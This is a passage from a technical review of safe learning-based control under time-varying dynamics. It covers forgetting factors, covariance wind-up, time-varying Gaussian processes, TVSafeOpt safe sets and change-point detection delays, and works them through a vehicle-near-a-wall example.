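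Without persistent excitation, the algorithm discards old information without new measurements to replace it. The uncertainty about the neglected constant then grows exponentially, an effect known as covariance wind-up. With λ = 0.98, the standard error of c grows by a factor of about 156 during ten seconds of standing still.

*Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a simulated wheeled robot's slip and friction changed four times over 5,000 steps, or 250 seconds. One model used 16 bell-shaped functions of position, each nearly zero except close to its own centre, so at any one time the data contained almost no information about most of them. P started at 100 in every direction and λ was 0.98, so in a direction without any data P would reach 100 × 0.98^(−5000),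 or about 7 × 10⁴⁵. The norm of the whole matrix reached 2.5 × 10⁴⁶. The model's average one-step prediction error was 1.95, compared with 0.013 for a model that did not learn online. When a controller used the model to steer the robot, the optimisation software failed at every step.

Some growth in uncertainty is useful for a safety filter. If the vehicle has stood still for ten minutes, ice may have formed under its wheels, and a wider band for c allows for that. But unlimited growth is harmful because a large P makes the estimate swing wildly at the next noisy measurement. A very wide band can also make the filter reject every command. Once the band for c includes values below −1, the filter cannot exclude the possibility that a command to back away from the wall would drive the vehicle into it.

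Researchers have found several ways to limit P, but these can make the confidence band less reliable. Lai and Bernstein discard old information only in the direction that the current measurement provides information about. This keeps P within limits even without persistent excitation. But a vehicle that stands still keeps its old, narrow band for c indefinitely, so the band may be wrong when the vehicle moves again. Their proof that the estimation error converges assumes fixed parameters and no noise.

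Gu and colleagues stop updating P while the prediction error is small, but keep updating the estimate. This reduced the average prediction error of the same model to 0.0011. They point out that P then no longer measures uncertainty and mainly sets the size of each correction, so a filter cannot derive a valid confidence band from it. Accurate prediction also did not guarantee good control. With the same rule, a model built from polynomials had a prediction error of only 0.002, but the robot's average tracking error was 36, compared with 0.04 with the model built from bell-shaped functions.

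### A bounded forgetting factor in a neural-network filter

Sweatland, Patil and Dixon (2024), in *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, use a forgetting factor with a built-in limit in a safety filter. A neural network learns the unknown f(x) while the system runs. A matrix Γ, which has the same role as P, sets how strongly new data change the network's weights. Old information decays at the rate

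r(t) = r₀(1 − ‖Γ‖/κ)

where r₀ is the maximum rate and κ is the largest permitted size of Γ. While the data are informative, Γ stays small and the algorithm forgets at nearly the full rate. When the data become uninformative, Γ grows towards κ, the rate falls to zero and the wind-up stops. Their simulations use r₀ = 2, which at the full rate amounts to a memory of half a second.

The filter also needs a bound on the error in the network's weights. Sweatland and colleagues prove that the error never exceeds

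√( A e^(−ct) + B(1 − e^(−ct)) )

where t is the time since the start, A reflects the largest possible initial error, B reflects the error that learning cannot remove, and c is the speed of convergence. (If this value exceeds a known initial bound, the filter uses the initial bound.) Persistent excitation makes c larger and the final error smaller. As the bound shrinks, the filter lets the system closer to the edge of the safe set. In a cruise-control simulation, the following car settled 1.27 m beyond the required distance, compared with 8.81 m under a worst-case filter.

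This bound depends on the time since the start and on constants fixed in advance, but not on how well the network currently predicts. The proof assumes a fixed f, and neither simulation changes f during a run. After a jump in f, the network could still learn the new dynamics, because the forgetting factor keeps Γ from vanishing. But the bound would stay at its small final value even though the true error was large again. The filter would have to reset t to zero at the jump, and the method has no test for detecting one.

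### Gaussian processes with a limited memory

A Gaussian process can forget in the same three ways. With restarts or a window, the formulas for μ and σ simply use fewer points. In the weighted version of Deng and colleagues, each new measurement has a weight 1/λ times that of the previous one, which has the same effect as multiplying all the old weights by λ. (Another option is to make time an input to the GP, so that measurements far apart in time are less correlated.)

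To prove an error bound for a changing function, researchers have to limit the change. Zhou and Shroff (2021), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, assume a variation budget V:

‖f₂ − f₁‖ + ‖f₃ − f₂‖ + … + ‖f_T − f_{T−1}‖ ≤ V

The norm is the RKHS norm from the confidence theorem. The budget limits only the total change, not the change at each step, so it allows abrupt changes as well as drift.

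Iten and colleagues adapt this approach to learning the dynamics of a machine that runs in episodes. Let f_n be the dynamics in episode n, and let the model use the data from episodes m to n − 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state and command z satisfies

|f_n(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) + ξ ( ‖f_{m+1} − f_m‖ + … + ‖f_n − f_{n−1}‖ )

ξ = 2k_max √((n − m)(1 + s²)γ) / s²

where k_max is an upper limit on k(z, z) and γ is the information gain. The first term is the usual confidence band. The second adds up all the change within the retained data and multiplies it by a factor that increases with the amount of data. Zhou and Shroff show where it comes from. They split the prediction error into the effect of noise, the pull of the GP towards its prior value of zero, and the differences between the current function and the older functions that produced the retained data.

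Suppose the dynamics jump once, by an amount J, and are otherwise fixed. As long as the model retains any data from before the jump, the second term of the bound is ξJ. For the vehicle, with a window of 100 measurements and each measurement treated as an episode, k_max = 1, s² = 0.25 and γ = 3.0. These values give ξ ≈ 155, so the bound exceeds 93 m/s for two seconds after the jump. The bound is correct but useless to a filter, because the actual error is at most about 0.6 m/s.

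When the last old measurement leaves the window, the second term drops to zero and the usual band is valid again. A sliding window therefore restores the guarantee after a fixed time, here two seconds, provided the dynamics do not jump again and the vehicle does not hit the wall during that time.

A sharper formula would not protect the vehicle during those two seconds. The average over the window is wrong by the full 0.6 m/s at the moment of the jump, so even an exact bound would start at the value the worst-case filter uses. The filter also cannot evaluate the second term, because that requires knowing whether a jump has occurred. Always assuming a jump gives the worst-case filter again, and omitting the term makes the band wrong after every jump.

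Deng and colleagues state this limitation. Their band contains the function with high probability while the function is fixed, but when it changes, their theorem guarantees only that the band contains a surrogate, roughly a weighted average of the past functions. Half a second after the vehicle's jump, with λ = 0.98, the 25 new measurements have about 40% of the total weight, so the surrogate is a push of −0.24 m/s, while the actual push is −0.6 m/s.

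A sliding window also widens the band when nothing changes. Zhou and Shroff's formula for β contains ln(1/δ) with restarts but ln(T/δ) with a window, where T is the length of the run. A longer run therefore needs a wider band, for the same reason that the vehicle needed 0.27 m/s for an hour.

### Experiments with restarts and windows

Iten and colleagues compared restarts and sliding windows with a learner that keeps all its data. In the pendulum simulation that showed the stale data problem, the torque limit was halved from the tenth episode on, and both restarts and windows recovered. The other experiments used neural networks instead of GPs. In simulations of a pendulum and two legged robots, motor strength decayed exponentially at three rates. Restarts and windows clearly reduced the loss of reward, with a memory of 20 episodes for the pendulum and 200 for the robots.

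They also tested restarts on a radio-controlled car that had to turn and park, which it did best by sliding into place. After episode 14, the maximum throttle dropped to a quarter of its value within three episodes, and the car had to learn to park without sliding. By episode 30, the learner with restarts could park, but the one that kept all the data could not. But the timing favoured the restarts, which came every 15 episodes, so the first one deleted the old data just after the throttle began to fall. If the change had begun halfway between two restarts, the model would have mixed old and new data for several episodes. Using an alarm to trigger the restart would make the result depend less on luck, but the alarm would also need time to detect the change.

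None of these experiments included a jump within a single step. Iten and colleagues leave abrupt shifts to future work and, for simplicity, assume in their analysis that the dynamics change only between episodes. Deng and colleagues did simulate abrupt changes, though not in a control task. Their algorithm searched for the maximum of an unknown function that changed completely after steps 100 and 200 of 500. Averaged over 100 runs, weighting did better than restarts and windows. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the data that the other two methods discard.

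### Bounds on lost performance

The theorems behind these methods limit regret, which is the reward a learner loses compared with one that always makes the best choice for the current function. For Iten and colleagues, the regret over N episodes with a memory of p episodes is at most of the order of

N √(γ³/p) + γ p^(3/2) V

up to logarithmic factors. A longer memory reduces the first term, because the model has more data, and increases the second, because more of the data are out of date. If the budget V grows slowly enough, a suitable p makes the average regret per episode tend to zero.

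Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, had earlier derived a regret bound for restarts when the function drifts at a steady rate. In their simulations, the regret rose just after each restart, when the algorithm had no data. They suggest handling sudden changes separately, for instance with change-point detection. Deng and colleagues prove a regret bound for weighting that has the same order as Zhou and Shroff's for restarts and windows. Cai (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Time-Varying Kernelized Bandits*, proves lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm, and *Near-Optimal Algorithm for Non-Stationary Kernelized Bandits* (2024) shows that existing methods come close to such bounds for common kernels.

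None of these bounds limits how often a system leaves its safe set. Suppose the push jumps once an hour and the vehicle makes bad decisions for two seconds each time. That is less than 0.06% of the hour, so it hardly affects the average reward, but the vehicle hits the wall in the first 0.2 seconds. The regret bound of Iten and colleagues also assumes that the reward per step lies between zero and a fixed maximum. A crash can therefore reduce the total reward by at most one episode's reward, and the next episode begins from a new starting state as if the crash had not happened.

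## When does a time-varying Gaussian process stay safe?

Restarts, windows and forgetting factors discard data by a fixed rule. A Gaussian process can achieve something similar if its kernel takes the time of each measurement as an additional input. Measurements far apart in time are then only weakly correlated, so old data gradually lose influence, and the uncertainty at a state grows back when the system has not measured there for a while. Several safe learning methods use such a kernel in their proofs, together with a limit on how much the safety constraint can change in one step.

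### Time as an input to the kernel

The usual construction, which *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lists among the standard assumptions of its field, multiplies two kernels:

k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = k_S(x, x′) · k_T(t, t′)

The spatial kernel k_S compares states, as before, and the temporal kernel k_T compares times. Bogunovic and colleagues use

k_T(t, t′) = (1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2)

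which they derive from a model of how the function changes:

f_{t+1} = √(1 − ε) f_t + √ε g_{t+1}

Here g_{t+1} is a random function drawn from the same GP as the first one and independent of everything before it. Each step replaces a little of the old function with a little of a new one. With ε = 0 the function stays fixed, and with ε = 1 it is independent of the previous one. The formulas for μ and σ² stay the same, except that each kernel value now includes the temporal factor, so data that contradict the model do not widen this band either.

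If ε = 0.0001 for the vehicle and the push has a standard deviation of 1 m/s before any data, σ settles at about 0.07 m/s after a few seconds of measuring, and each new measurement gets about 2% of the weight. The Gaussian process then behaves almost exactly like the estimator with a forgetting factor of 0.98, so it also needs about 1.8 seconds to recover from the jump. If measurements stop, σ under the temporal kernel rises to 0.10 m/s after one second and 0.51 m/s after a minute, but never above 1 m/s, whereas the covariance in recursive least squares can grow without limit.

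The kernel models a function that changes at what Bogunovic and colleagues call a steady rate. With ε = 0.0001, a typical change per step is 0.01 m/s. The jump of 0.6 m/s is 60 times that, which is too large for the model. Increasing ε doesn't help much. For a jump of 0.6 m/s to be a two-standard-deviation event, ε has to be about 0.09, and a band of two standard deviations then extends 0.86 m/s on each side, compared with 0.6 m/s for the worst-case filter.

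### How TVSafeOpt carries a safe set forward

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, by Jialin Li and colleagues, introduces TVSafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine's settings while the machine runs but does not correct individual motor commands. At each time step, it picks one setting x from a finite list, applies it, and measures the reward and one or more safety values c(x, t). A setting is safe at time t if all its safety values are at least zero. The safe set is the set of settings that the algorithm currently classifies as safe.

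The designer supplies a bound L(t) on the change in any safety value between steps t and t + 1, whatever the setting:

|c(x, t + 1) − c(x, t)| ≤ L(t) for all x

This is a Lipschitz bound in time. A second constant, L_x, limits how fast the safety value changes between settings. Each time step then runs as follows.

1. The GP gives a confidence interval for every setting, Q_t(x) = μ ± βσ.
2. The algorithm takes the interval from the previous step, extends it by L(t − 1) at both ends, and keeps the part that overlaps with the new one: C_t(x) = (C_{t−1}(x) ⊕ [−L(t−1), L(t−1)]) ∩ Q_t(x). The symbol ⊕ stands for the extension.
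3. Let ℓ_t(x) be the lower end of C_t(x). A setting x′ enters the new safe set if some setting x in the old one satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L_x·d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ 0, where d is the distance between the two settings. With several constraints, this must hold for each.
4. If the safe set is empty, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it considers the settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one it is most uncertain about.

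With L = 0, step 2 becomes the overlap rule of Baumann and colleagues, under which an interval can only shrink. The extension lets an interval follow a value that changes over time, and step 3 allows the safe set to lose members.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting is safe whenever the algorithm includes it in the safe set. The proof uses the fact that, with this probability, the GP intervals Q_t(x) contain the true values at all settings and times. Suppose they do, and that the value at the previous step lay in C_{t−1}(x). The value has since moved by at most L(t − 1), so it lies in both the extended interval and Q_t(x), and therefore in their overlap, C_t(x). By induction, this holds at every step. If x′ passes the test in step 3, its true safety value is then at least ℓ_t(x) − L_x·d(x, x′), which is at least L(t) and therefore positive.

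Besides correct values for L(t) and L_x, the theorem requires independent noise with light tails, some settings that are safe at the start, and a known bound B on the RKHS norm of the safety function over settings and time together. The safety values of the starting settings must be at least L(0), because the algorithm initialises the intervals for those settings at L(0) and the induction fails if the values are smaller. Li and colleagues ask only that these values be positive.

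The multiplier is β = B + s√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), where s measures the noise and γ is the information gain. γ grows slowly when the function is fixed, because each new measurement adds less information, but it grows roughly in proportion to time when the function keeps changing, because there is always more to learn. For the vehicle with ε = 0.0001, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the band extends 0.25 m/s on each side after ten seconds, passes 0.6 m/s after about three and a half minutes and reaches 2.2 m/s after an hour. The formula is far too cautious, but a designer who took it literally would soon be better off with the worst-case filter, even without a jump.

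*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) avoids this growth for the drift model of Bogunovic and colleagues. Its multiplier stays constant because its confidence bound only has to hold in each round separately. This is enough to limit expected regret, but a safety proof needs the bound to hold in all rounds at once.

### Experiments with moving constraints

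In Li and colleagues' first experiment, the safe region is a disc of radius 1 whose centre moves one unit away and back every 50 steps. The algorithm chooses among 10,000 points on a grid and starts from a single safe point, which later becomes unsafe as the disc moves. SafeOpt never removes that point from its safe set. Over five runs, TVSafeOpt had 99.99% fewer violations than SafeOpt. An event-triggered version of SafeOpt had only 84.4% fewer, because its trigger is insensitive to continuous change. The tradeoff was that TVSafeOpt covered 21% less of the truly safe region.

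The second experiment simulates a gas compressor station. Three identical compressors share a demand that varies over time, and each loses efficiency as it degrades. The baseline follows the common practice of replacing the curved operating limits with straight lines.

| Change relative to the straight-line baseline | SafeOpt | TVSafeOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | −89.2% | −96.8% |
| Share of the truly safe region covered | −35.7% | −61.0% |
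| Cumulative regret | +95.8% | +178.3% |

TVSafeOpt was again the safest and the most expensive. But its safe sets still contained some unsafe settings, which under the theorem should happen with probability at most δ, so some assumption probably did not hold. The problem may be the margin L(t). The constants are hard to estimate, and the paper's appendix offers a practical version, not covered by the proof, that counts a setting as safe if its lower bound is at least zero, with no margin for the next step. The parameters listed for the moving disc include no value for L(t), which suggests that this version produced the results. To satisfy the theorem in the disc example, L(t) would have to reach about 0.37 when the disc moves fastest, while the safety value at the disc's centre is only 1.

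### What a possible jump does to the safe set

Suppose a safety value may jump by J at an unknown time. L(t) must then be at least J throughout the run, as must the bound of Hamoud and colleagues on the speed of change. Under step 3, the safe set therefore keeps only settings with a lower bound of at least J, from the start of the run.

Parking the vehicle near the wall is a simpler task that illustrates this. A controller with a gain of 1 per second aims for a gap of x metres by commanding u = x − h. With a push d, the vehicle comes to rest x + d metres from the wall, and this resting gap is the safety value. Every ten seconds, TVSafeOpt chooses x from the settings 10, 20, … , 80 cm. In this example, its lower bound is always 5 cm below the true resting gap. If the push drifts from zero to −0.6 m/s over ten minutes, the resting gap changes by 1 cm per round, and L = 1 cm is enough. If the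 push may jump by 0.6 m/s, L has to be 60 cm.

| Situation | Push d | L | Settings in the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, at the start | 0 m/s | 1 cm | 10 to 80 cm |
| Drift, after five minutes | −0.3 m/s | 1 cm | 40 to 80 cm |
| Drift, after ten minutes | −0.6 m/s | 1 cm | 70 and 80 cm |
| Jump possible, before it happens | 0 m/s | 60 cm | 70 and 80 cm |
| Jump possible, after it has happened | −0.6 m/s | 60 cm | none |

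Under drift, the algorithm drops the close settings one by one as they become dangerous, and it still has two left at the end. If a jump is possible, it has to avoid the close settings from the start. This protects the vehicle when the jump happens. Parked at 70 cm, it slides to 10 cm and stops. But the lower bounds are now 5 and 15 cm, below the required 60 cm, so the safe set is empty and the algorithm stops.

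Both remaining settings are safe, but the algorithm rejects them because L(t) limits how far the safety value can move in one step, not where it can end up. The algorithm must therefore allow for a second jump, to −1.2 m/s. The worst-case filter uses a limit on the push itself, so it could keep operating. A dwell time would also rule out the second jump, and L(t) could then be small for a while. But the designer fixes L(t) in advance, and the algorithm could lower it at the right moment only if it knew the jump had happened.

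If the designer keeps L at 1 cm but the push jumps, a vehicle parked at 10 cm hits the wall. The old interval for that setting runs from 5 to 15 cm, and the extended one from 4 to 16 cm. Measurements that place the resting point 50 cm behind the wall do not overlap with the extended interval.

The difficulty comes from not knowing when the change will happen. L(t) can differ from step to step, so when a drone drops a parcel on command, the designer can set L(t) high for that step and low for the rest. Li and colleagues also prove that TVSafeOpt finds a nearly optimal setting once the problem stops changing, but the result weakens as the sum of all the L(t) grows. They consider a tight bound on this sum reasonable when the system changes slowly. If L(t) = J at every step, the sum grows until the theorem guarantees nothing beyond the starting settings.

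### A smooth kernel and a discontinuity

The example assumed that the GP's intervals were right after the jump. The theorem ensures this only if the norm of the safety function is below B, and a jump violates that condition even when L(t) is large enough.

Under the kernel of Bogunovic and colleagues, the squared norm of a sequence of pushes has one term per step, (d_{t+1} − √(1−ε)·d_t)²/ε. A drift of 0.6 m/s over ten minutes gives a norm of about 0.6, while the same change in a single step gives 0.6/√0.0001 = 60. For the theorem to cover the jump, B must be at least 60, and since β is at least B, the band is more than 4 m/s wide on each side.

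This kernel is rougher than the one Li and colleagues use for the moving disc, a squared exponential kernel in time, exp(−(t − t′)²/(2·15²)), which describes very smooth functions. Under the squared exponential kernel, a safety value that is zero for ten steps and 0.6 at the eleventh has a norm of at least 190 million. In continuous time, no function with a jump has a finite norm under either kernel.

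A smooth kernel also distorts the prediction. Suppose the GP has two exact measurements, 0 at one step and J at the next. The squared exponential kernel above then predicts 1.99J for the following step, because a smooth function that changes by J in one step will probably keep changing at about the same rate. The rougher kernel predicts almost exactly J. The overshoot makes the algorithm more cautious if the safety value has jumped down, but overstates how safe the setting is if the value has jumped up.

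Researchers have tried rougher kernels and weaker assumptions about the norm. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) considers machines that tune their own controllers at the same time and can only communicate with their neighbours. Adjustments by distant machines therefore make each machine's reward appear to change with time. In a test with three machines, the reward changed most abruptly near the middle of the run, when the machines explored most, so the temporal kernel includes a rough component weighted most heavily then. This works because the designers know roughly when to expect the abrupt changes. The rough component still describes continuous functions, and the safety intervals still need a known norm bound.

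*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replaces SafeOpt's guess of the norm with a deliberately high estimate from the data, for functions that do not change. For the vehicle, this estimate would be based only on the smooth history before the jump, and by the two-worlds argument that history contains no evidence of a norm of 60.

Another option is to drop the norm altogether. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* proposes LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety relies only on a known Lipschitz bound. Extending this idea to time would remove the problem with smooth kernels, but the Lipschitz bound per time step would still have to be J. The lower bound from a measurement would then fall by J with every step, so old data would be nearly worthless.

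Kernel parameters matter even without jumps. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews reports of safety violations caused by wrong kernel parameters, and notes that how to choose them for a truly unknown function is not always clear. A temporal kernel adds at least one more parameter, the speed of change, and estimating it from a quiet period gives a value that is too low.

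### Other methods for time-varying safety

TVSafeOpt tunes settings between measurements, whereas a safety filter has to steer a machine from one state to the next. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) had earlier treated a problem closer to the safety filter's. Its algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, moves a robot over a grid on which the safety of each cell changes with time. A cell may be safe when the robot arrives but have no safe neighbour a moment later, so the robot may enter a cell only if it can go on to one that will be safe at the next step. To decide this in advance, the algorithm subtracts the largest possible change over two steps from the latest lower bounds on safety. If a jump of J may occur at any step, this margin is at least 2J.

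In 100 simulations on random 20 × 20 grids, the robot never entered an unsafe cell, but it did in 36 runs when its model ignored time. In a simulation of a solar-powered rover near the lunar south pole, where safety meant enough light, the rover took no unsafe actions, compared with 17 when its model ignored time. Both tests contained only limited changes. The random grids were designed to change by a small amount per step, and for the rover Wachi and colleagues filled in 200 time steps by linear interpolation between five real images. They also set the confidence parameter to 2 throughout, although their theorem requires a value whose formula includes a factor of 300, so the results are encouraging but do not test the theorem. The most important limitation here, which they state in a footnote, is that the method does not address hazards that suddenly emerge between one step and the next.

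Li and colleagues compare TVSafeOpt with three other methods. The table gives their assessment, with ST-SafeMDP added.

| Method | How it handles change | Safety guarantee | Safe choices known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive GoOSE | Spatio-temporal kernel | Yes | For every time |
| Contextual SafeOpt | Spatio-temporal kernel | Yes | For every time |
| Event-triggered SafeOpt | Event detection | No | For every time |
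| TVSafeOpt | Spatio-temporal kernel and L(t) | Yes | At the start only |
| ST-SafeMDP | Spatio-temporal kernel and a limit on change per step | Yes | At the start only |

Li and colleagues say event-triggered SafeOpt has no safety guarantee because its trigger may miss a change. Under drift, the last two methods have a clear advantage, since engineers can more easily name a setting that is safe today than one that will be safe next year. After a jump, a method that has a safe setting for all times has the advantage because it can return to that setting when its model fails. TVSafeOpt has no safe setting to return to once its safe set is empty.

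Other recent work reports how often the system was safe, without guaranteeing safety for the whole run. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer, 2025) presents a method for learning an accurate model of a changing system, such as an engine under calibration, from few measurements. The method chooses the measurement that most reduces the model's average uncertainty over present and future times, from those with at least a 97.7% probability of being safe under the GP. In a simulation with seasonal change, more than 99.5% of the measurements were safe. In one with strong drift, where the safe region shrank by half, the share was between 96.2% and 96.5%. According to Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer, the share can fall short of the target because the 97.7% applies to a point drawn at random, while the algorithm picks its points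 deliberately and these may be riskier.

*Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) applies a time-varying GP to an optical instrument whose beam slowly drifts. In simulations with linear drift, the algorithm had to keep the beam's position accurate without letting its intensity fall below 90% of the initial value. The intensity stayed above this limit in the run the paper shows, and across ten runs, almost 80% of the samples had a position error below one micrometre. A brief loss of intensity spoils a measurement, which is much less serious than a collision.

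*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), which concerns medical treatment, handles gradual drift and change points separately and aims for a chosen overall rate of violations. For drift, it calculates how fast the patients' characteristics change. For change points, if new patients may differ from those in the calibration data, the algorithm observes them for a fixed number of steps, then reweights the old data accordingly. A vehicle 10 cm from the wall would also need a safe command during those steps.

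## How quickly can a change in the dynamics be detected?

The methods described so far forget old data at a rate the designer fixes in advance, even when nothing has changed. A change-point detector can avoid this. It monitors the model's prediction errors and raises an alarm when they stop looking like noise, and the filter discards its old data only after an alarm. The detection delay is the time from a change to the alarm that reports it. Statisticians proved in the 1970s and 1980s how short this delay can be on average. The minimum depends on how much information each measurement provides about the change, which in a control system depends on what the controller is doing at the time.

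### Adding up weak evidence

A prediction error is the difference between a measurement and the value that the model predicted for it. The vehicle's estimate of the push is zero, and its prediction errors scatter around zero before the jump and around −0.6 m/s after it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The raw measurements would be a poor guide, because a machine's speed and position constantly change for ordinary reasons. *O-MAGIC* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which detects parameter changes in systems of differential equations, points out that a measured quantity can swing widely without any parameter changing, and that a changed parameter may hardly show in the measured quantities.

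The simplest detector is the Shewhart chart from industrial quality control, which raises an alarm when a single error passes a limit. If the vehicle's designer accepts one false alarm a day, or one in 4.32 million measurements, the limit has to be about −2.5 m/s. Even after the jump, only about one measurement in 16,000 gives an error that low, so the alarm takes more than five minutes on average.

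The cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines the evidence from many readings. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, explain how it works. Let f₀ be the probability density of the errors before the change and f₁ the density after it. Each error y gets a score

ℓ(y) = ln( f₁(y) / f₀(y) )

which is positive if the new dynamics explain the error better than the old ones. The detector keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold b:

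Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(yₙ)), with W₀ = 0

For the vehicle, the score is −2.4y − 0.72. It averages −0.72 before the jump, so the floor at zero keeps the total near zero, and +0.72 after it, so the total climbs. Without the floor, the total would fall to about −130,000 in an hour of normal running and would take another hour to return to zero after a jump.

### The shortest possible delay

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms, but more of them are false. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence whose mean shifts at sample 500 by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 samples later. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make detection much faster, but it causes a false alarm at sample 112.

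In 1971, Gary Lorden worked out the best possible compromise. Let γ be the mean number of samples between false alarms (not the information gain of the earlier sections). Among all detectors with this γ, Lorden looked for the smallest expected delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable data before it. When false alarms are rare, the best value is

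expected delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the old distribution, which equals the average score per sample after the change. CUSUM achieves this value in the limit of ever rarer false alarms. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ.

In the formula, ln γ is the threshold that keeps false alarms at least γ samples apart on average, and D is the amount the total rises towards that threshold with each sample after the change.

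If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance before and after the change, D is the square of the jump divided by twice that variance. For the vehicle, D = 0.6²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.72 per sample. With one false alarm a day at 50 samples a second, γ is 4.32 million and ln γ is 15.3, so the expected delay is about 21 samples, or 0.42 seconds.

| Size of the jump | One false alarm an hour | One a day | One a year |
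|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 0.34 s | 0.42 s | 0.59 s |
| 0.3 m/s | 1.3 s | 1.7 s | 2.4 s |
| 0.15 m/s | 5.4 s | 6.8 s | 9.4 s |

Halving the jump quadruples the delay, and halving the noise cuts it to a quarter. Making false alarms rarer increases the delay much less, because the delay depends on γ only through its logarithm.

The formula leaves out the overshoot, the small amount by which the last score usually carries the total past the threshold. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to Lorden's work, explains that an inequality he published in 1970 limits the average overshoot. For the vehicle, the overshoot adds at most 3.3 samples to the expected delay, so the expected delay with a threshold of 15.3 is below half a second.

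These figures are averages for a detector that is given the size of the jump in advance. About one jump in a hundred takes more than 0.9 seconds to detect, so a designer who wants 99% confidence has to plan for more than twice the average delay. Even the average delay is too long for the vehicle resting 10 cm from the wall, which hits the wall after nine measurements. Reducing the average delay to nine measurements would mean accepting false alarms less than a minute apart.

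The theory also assumes that the errors are independent. But a gust of wind that lasts half a second shifts 25 consecutive readings in the same direction, which CUSUM cannot distinguish from a lasting change.

If the model adapts quickly, the detector may never raise an alarm. Suppose the prediction errors come from the estimator with a forgetting factor of 0.98. As the estimate moves towards the new push, the errors shrink and the scores fall. On average, the total peaks at about 11, below the threshold of 15.3, some 35 samples after the jump. The estimate is then still wrong by 0.3 m/s, three times what the filter allows for. The detector should therefore compare the measurements with a copy of the model that adapts slowly or not at all.

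### Jumps of unknown size

The designer rarely knows the size of the change. If the vehicle's detector is set for a change of −0.6 m/s but the push changes by only −0.3 m/s, the average score after the change is zero. The total then reaches the threshold only through random fluctuations, after about 3.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 seconds for a detector with the right setting. A change of −0.2 m/s, still twice the error that the filter allows for, takes about a minute to detect.

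The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) avoids the guess. After each reading, the detector considers every possible starting time k for the change and finds the jump that best fits the errors since then. For normally distributed errors with variance s², this gives

Gₙ = max over k of (y_k + … + yₙ)² / (2s²(n − k + 1))

The best-fitting jump differs for each possible starting time k, so the detector can't update a single total as CUSUM does and must recheck the possible starting times after each reading. Xie and colleagues describe versions that check only a limited window of past starting times. In certain cases, with a well-chosen window, these achieve the best possible delay when false alarms are very rare. The right threshold is often hard to calculate for complicated models. Sun and colleagues simulate change-free data from their fitted model and use the largest ratio in those data as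 the threshold. This worked in their experiments but does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) presents MBCD, a method that requires the designer to choose the smallest change worth detecting. MBCD learns a neural-network model of the dynamics for each set of conditions that a robot meets. It keeps one CUSUM total for each stored model and another for new conditions. When only one quantity is measured, the total for new conditions rises whenever the current model is wrong by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. When a total crosses the threshold, MBCD switches to the matching model or starts a new one.

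MBCD was tested on a simulated running robot with changes such as a headwind, a disabled joint and a joint whose motor turned the wrong way. The threshold was 100, which in theory means about one false alarm in 10⁴³ steps. Most alarms still came within a few steps of the change, evidently because the changes made the old model's predictions very bad. The vehicle's detector, whose score rises by 0.72 per sample, would need 2.8 seconds to reach the same threshold.

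MBCD did not detect the headwind and used the model for normal conditions. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind hardly changed the robot's motion, so the robot lost little reward. A safety filter can also tolerate an undetected change if the change fits within its error band, so the designer should use that band to determine the smallest change worth detecting. The optimality results that Alegre and colleagues cite for CUSUM assume known distributions, but MBCD has to learn them, so it starts the detector only after a warm-up period in each new set of conditions. They consider some such period necessary because, if conditions could change arbitrarily fast, one could construct cases in which every method fails.

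### A probability for every possible change time

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible run length r, which is the number of readings since the last change. With each new reading y, a run either continues or ends:

P(r + 1, data up to y) = P(r, earlier data) · p(y | r) · (1 − H)

P(0, data up to y) = Σ_r P(r, earlier data) · p(y | r) · H

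Here p(y | r) is the probability of the new reading under a model that uses only the last r readings, and H is the hazard, the assumed probability of a change at each step. Dividing these values by their sum gives the probability of each run length. To predict the next reading, the method averages the models' predictions over all run lengths, weighted by these probabilities.

Unlike a standard GP, this method becomes less certain when the data contradict it. Adams and MacKay applied it to 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where the mean shifts abruptly between layers of rock. The predicted spread widened immediately after a shift, because the model for a new run has few data. Computing time per reading grows with the length of the record, but the algorithm can drop run lengths whose probability is negligible.

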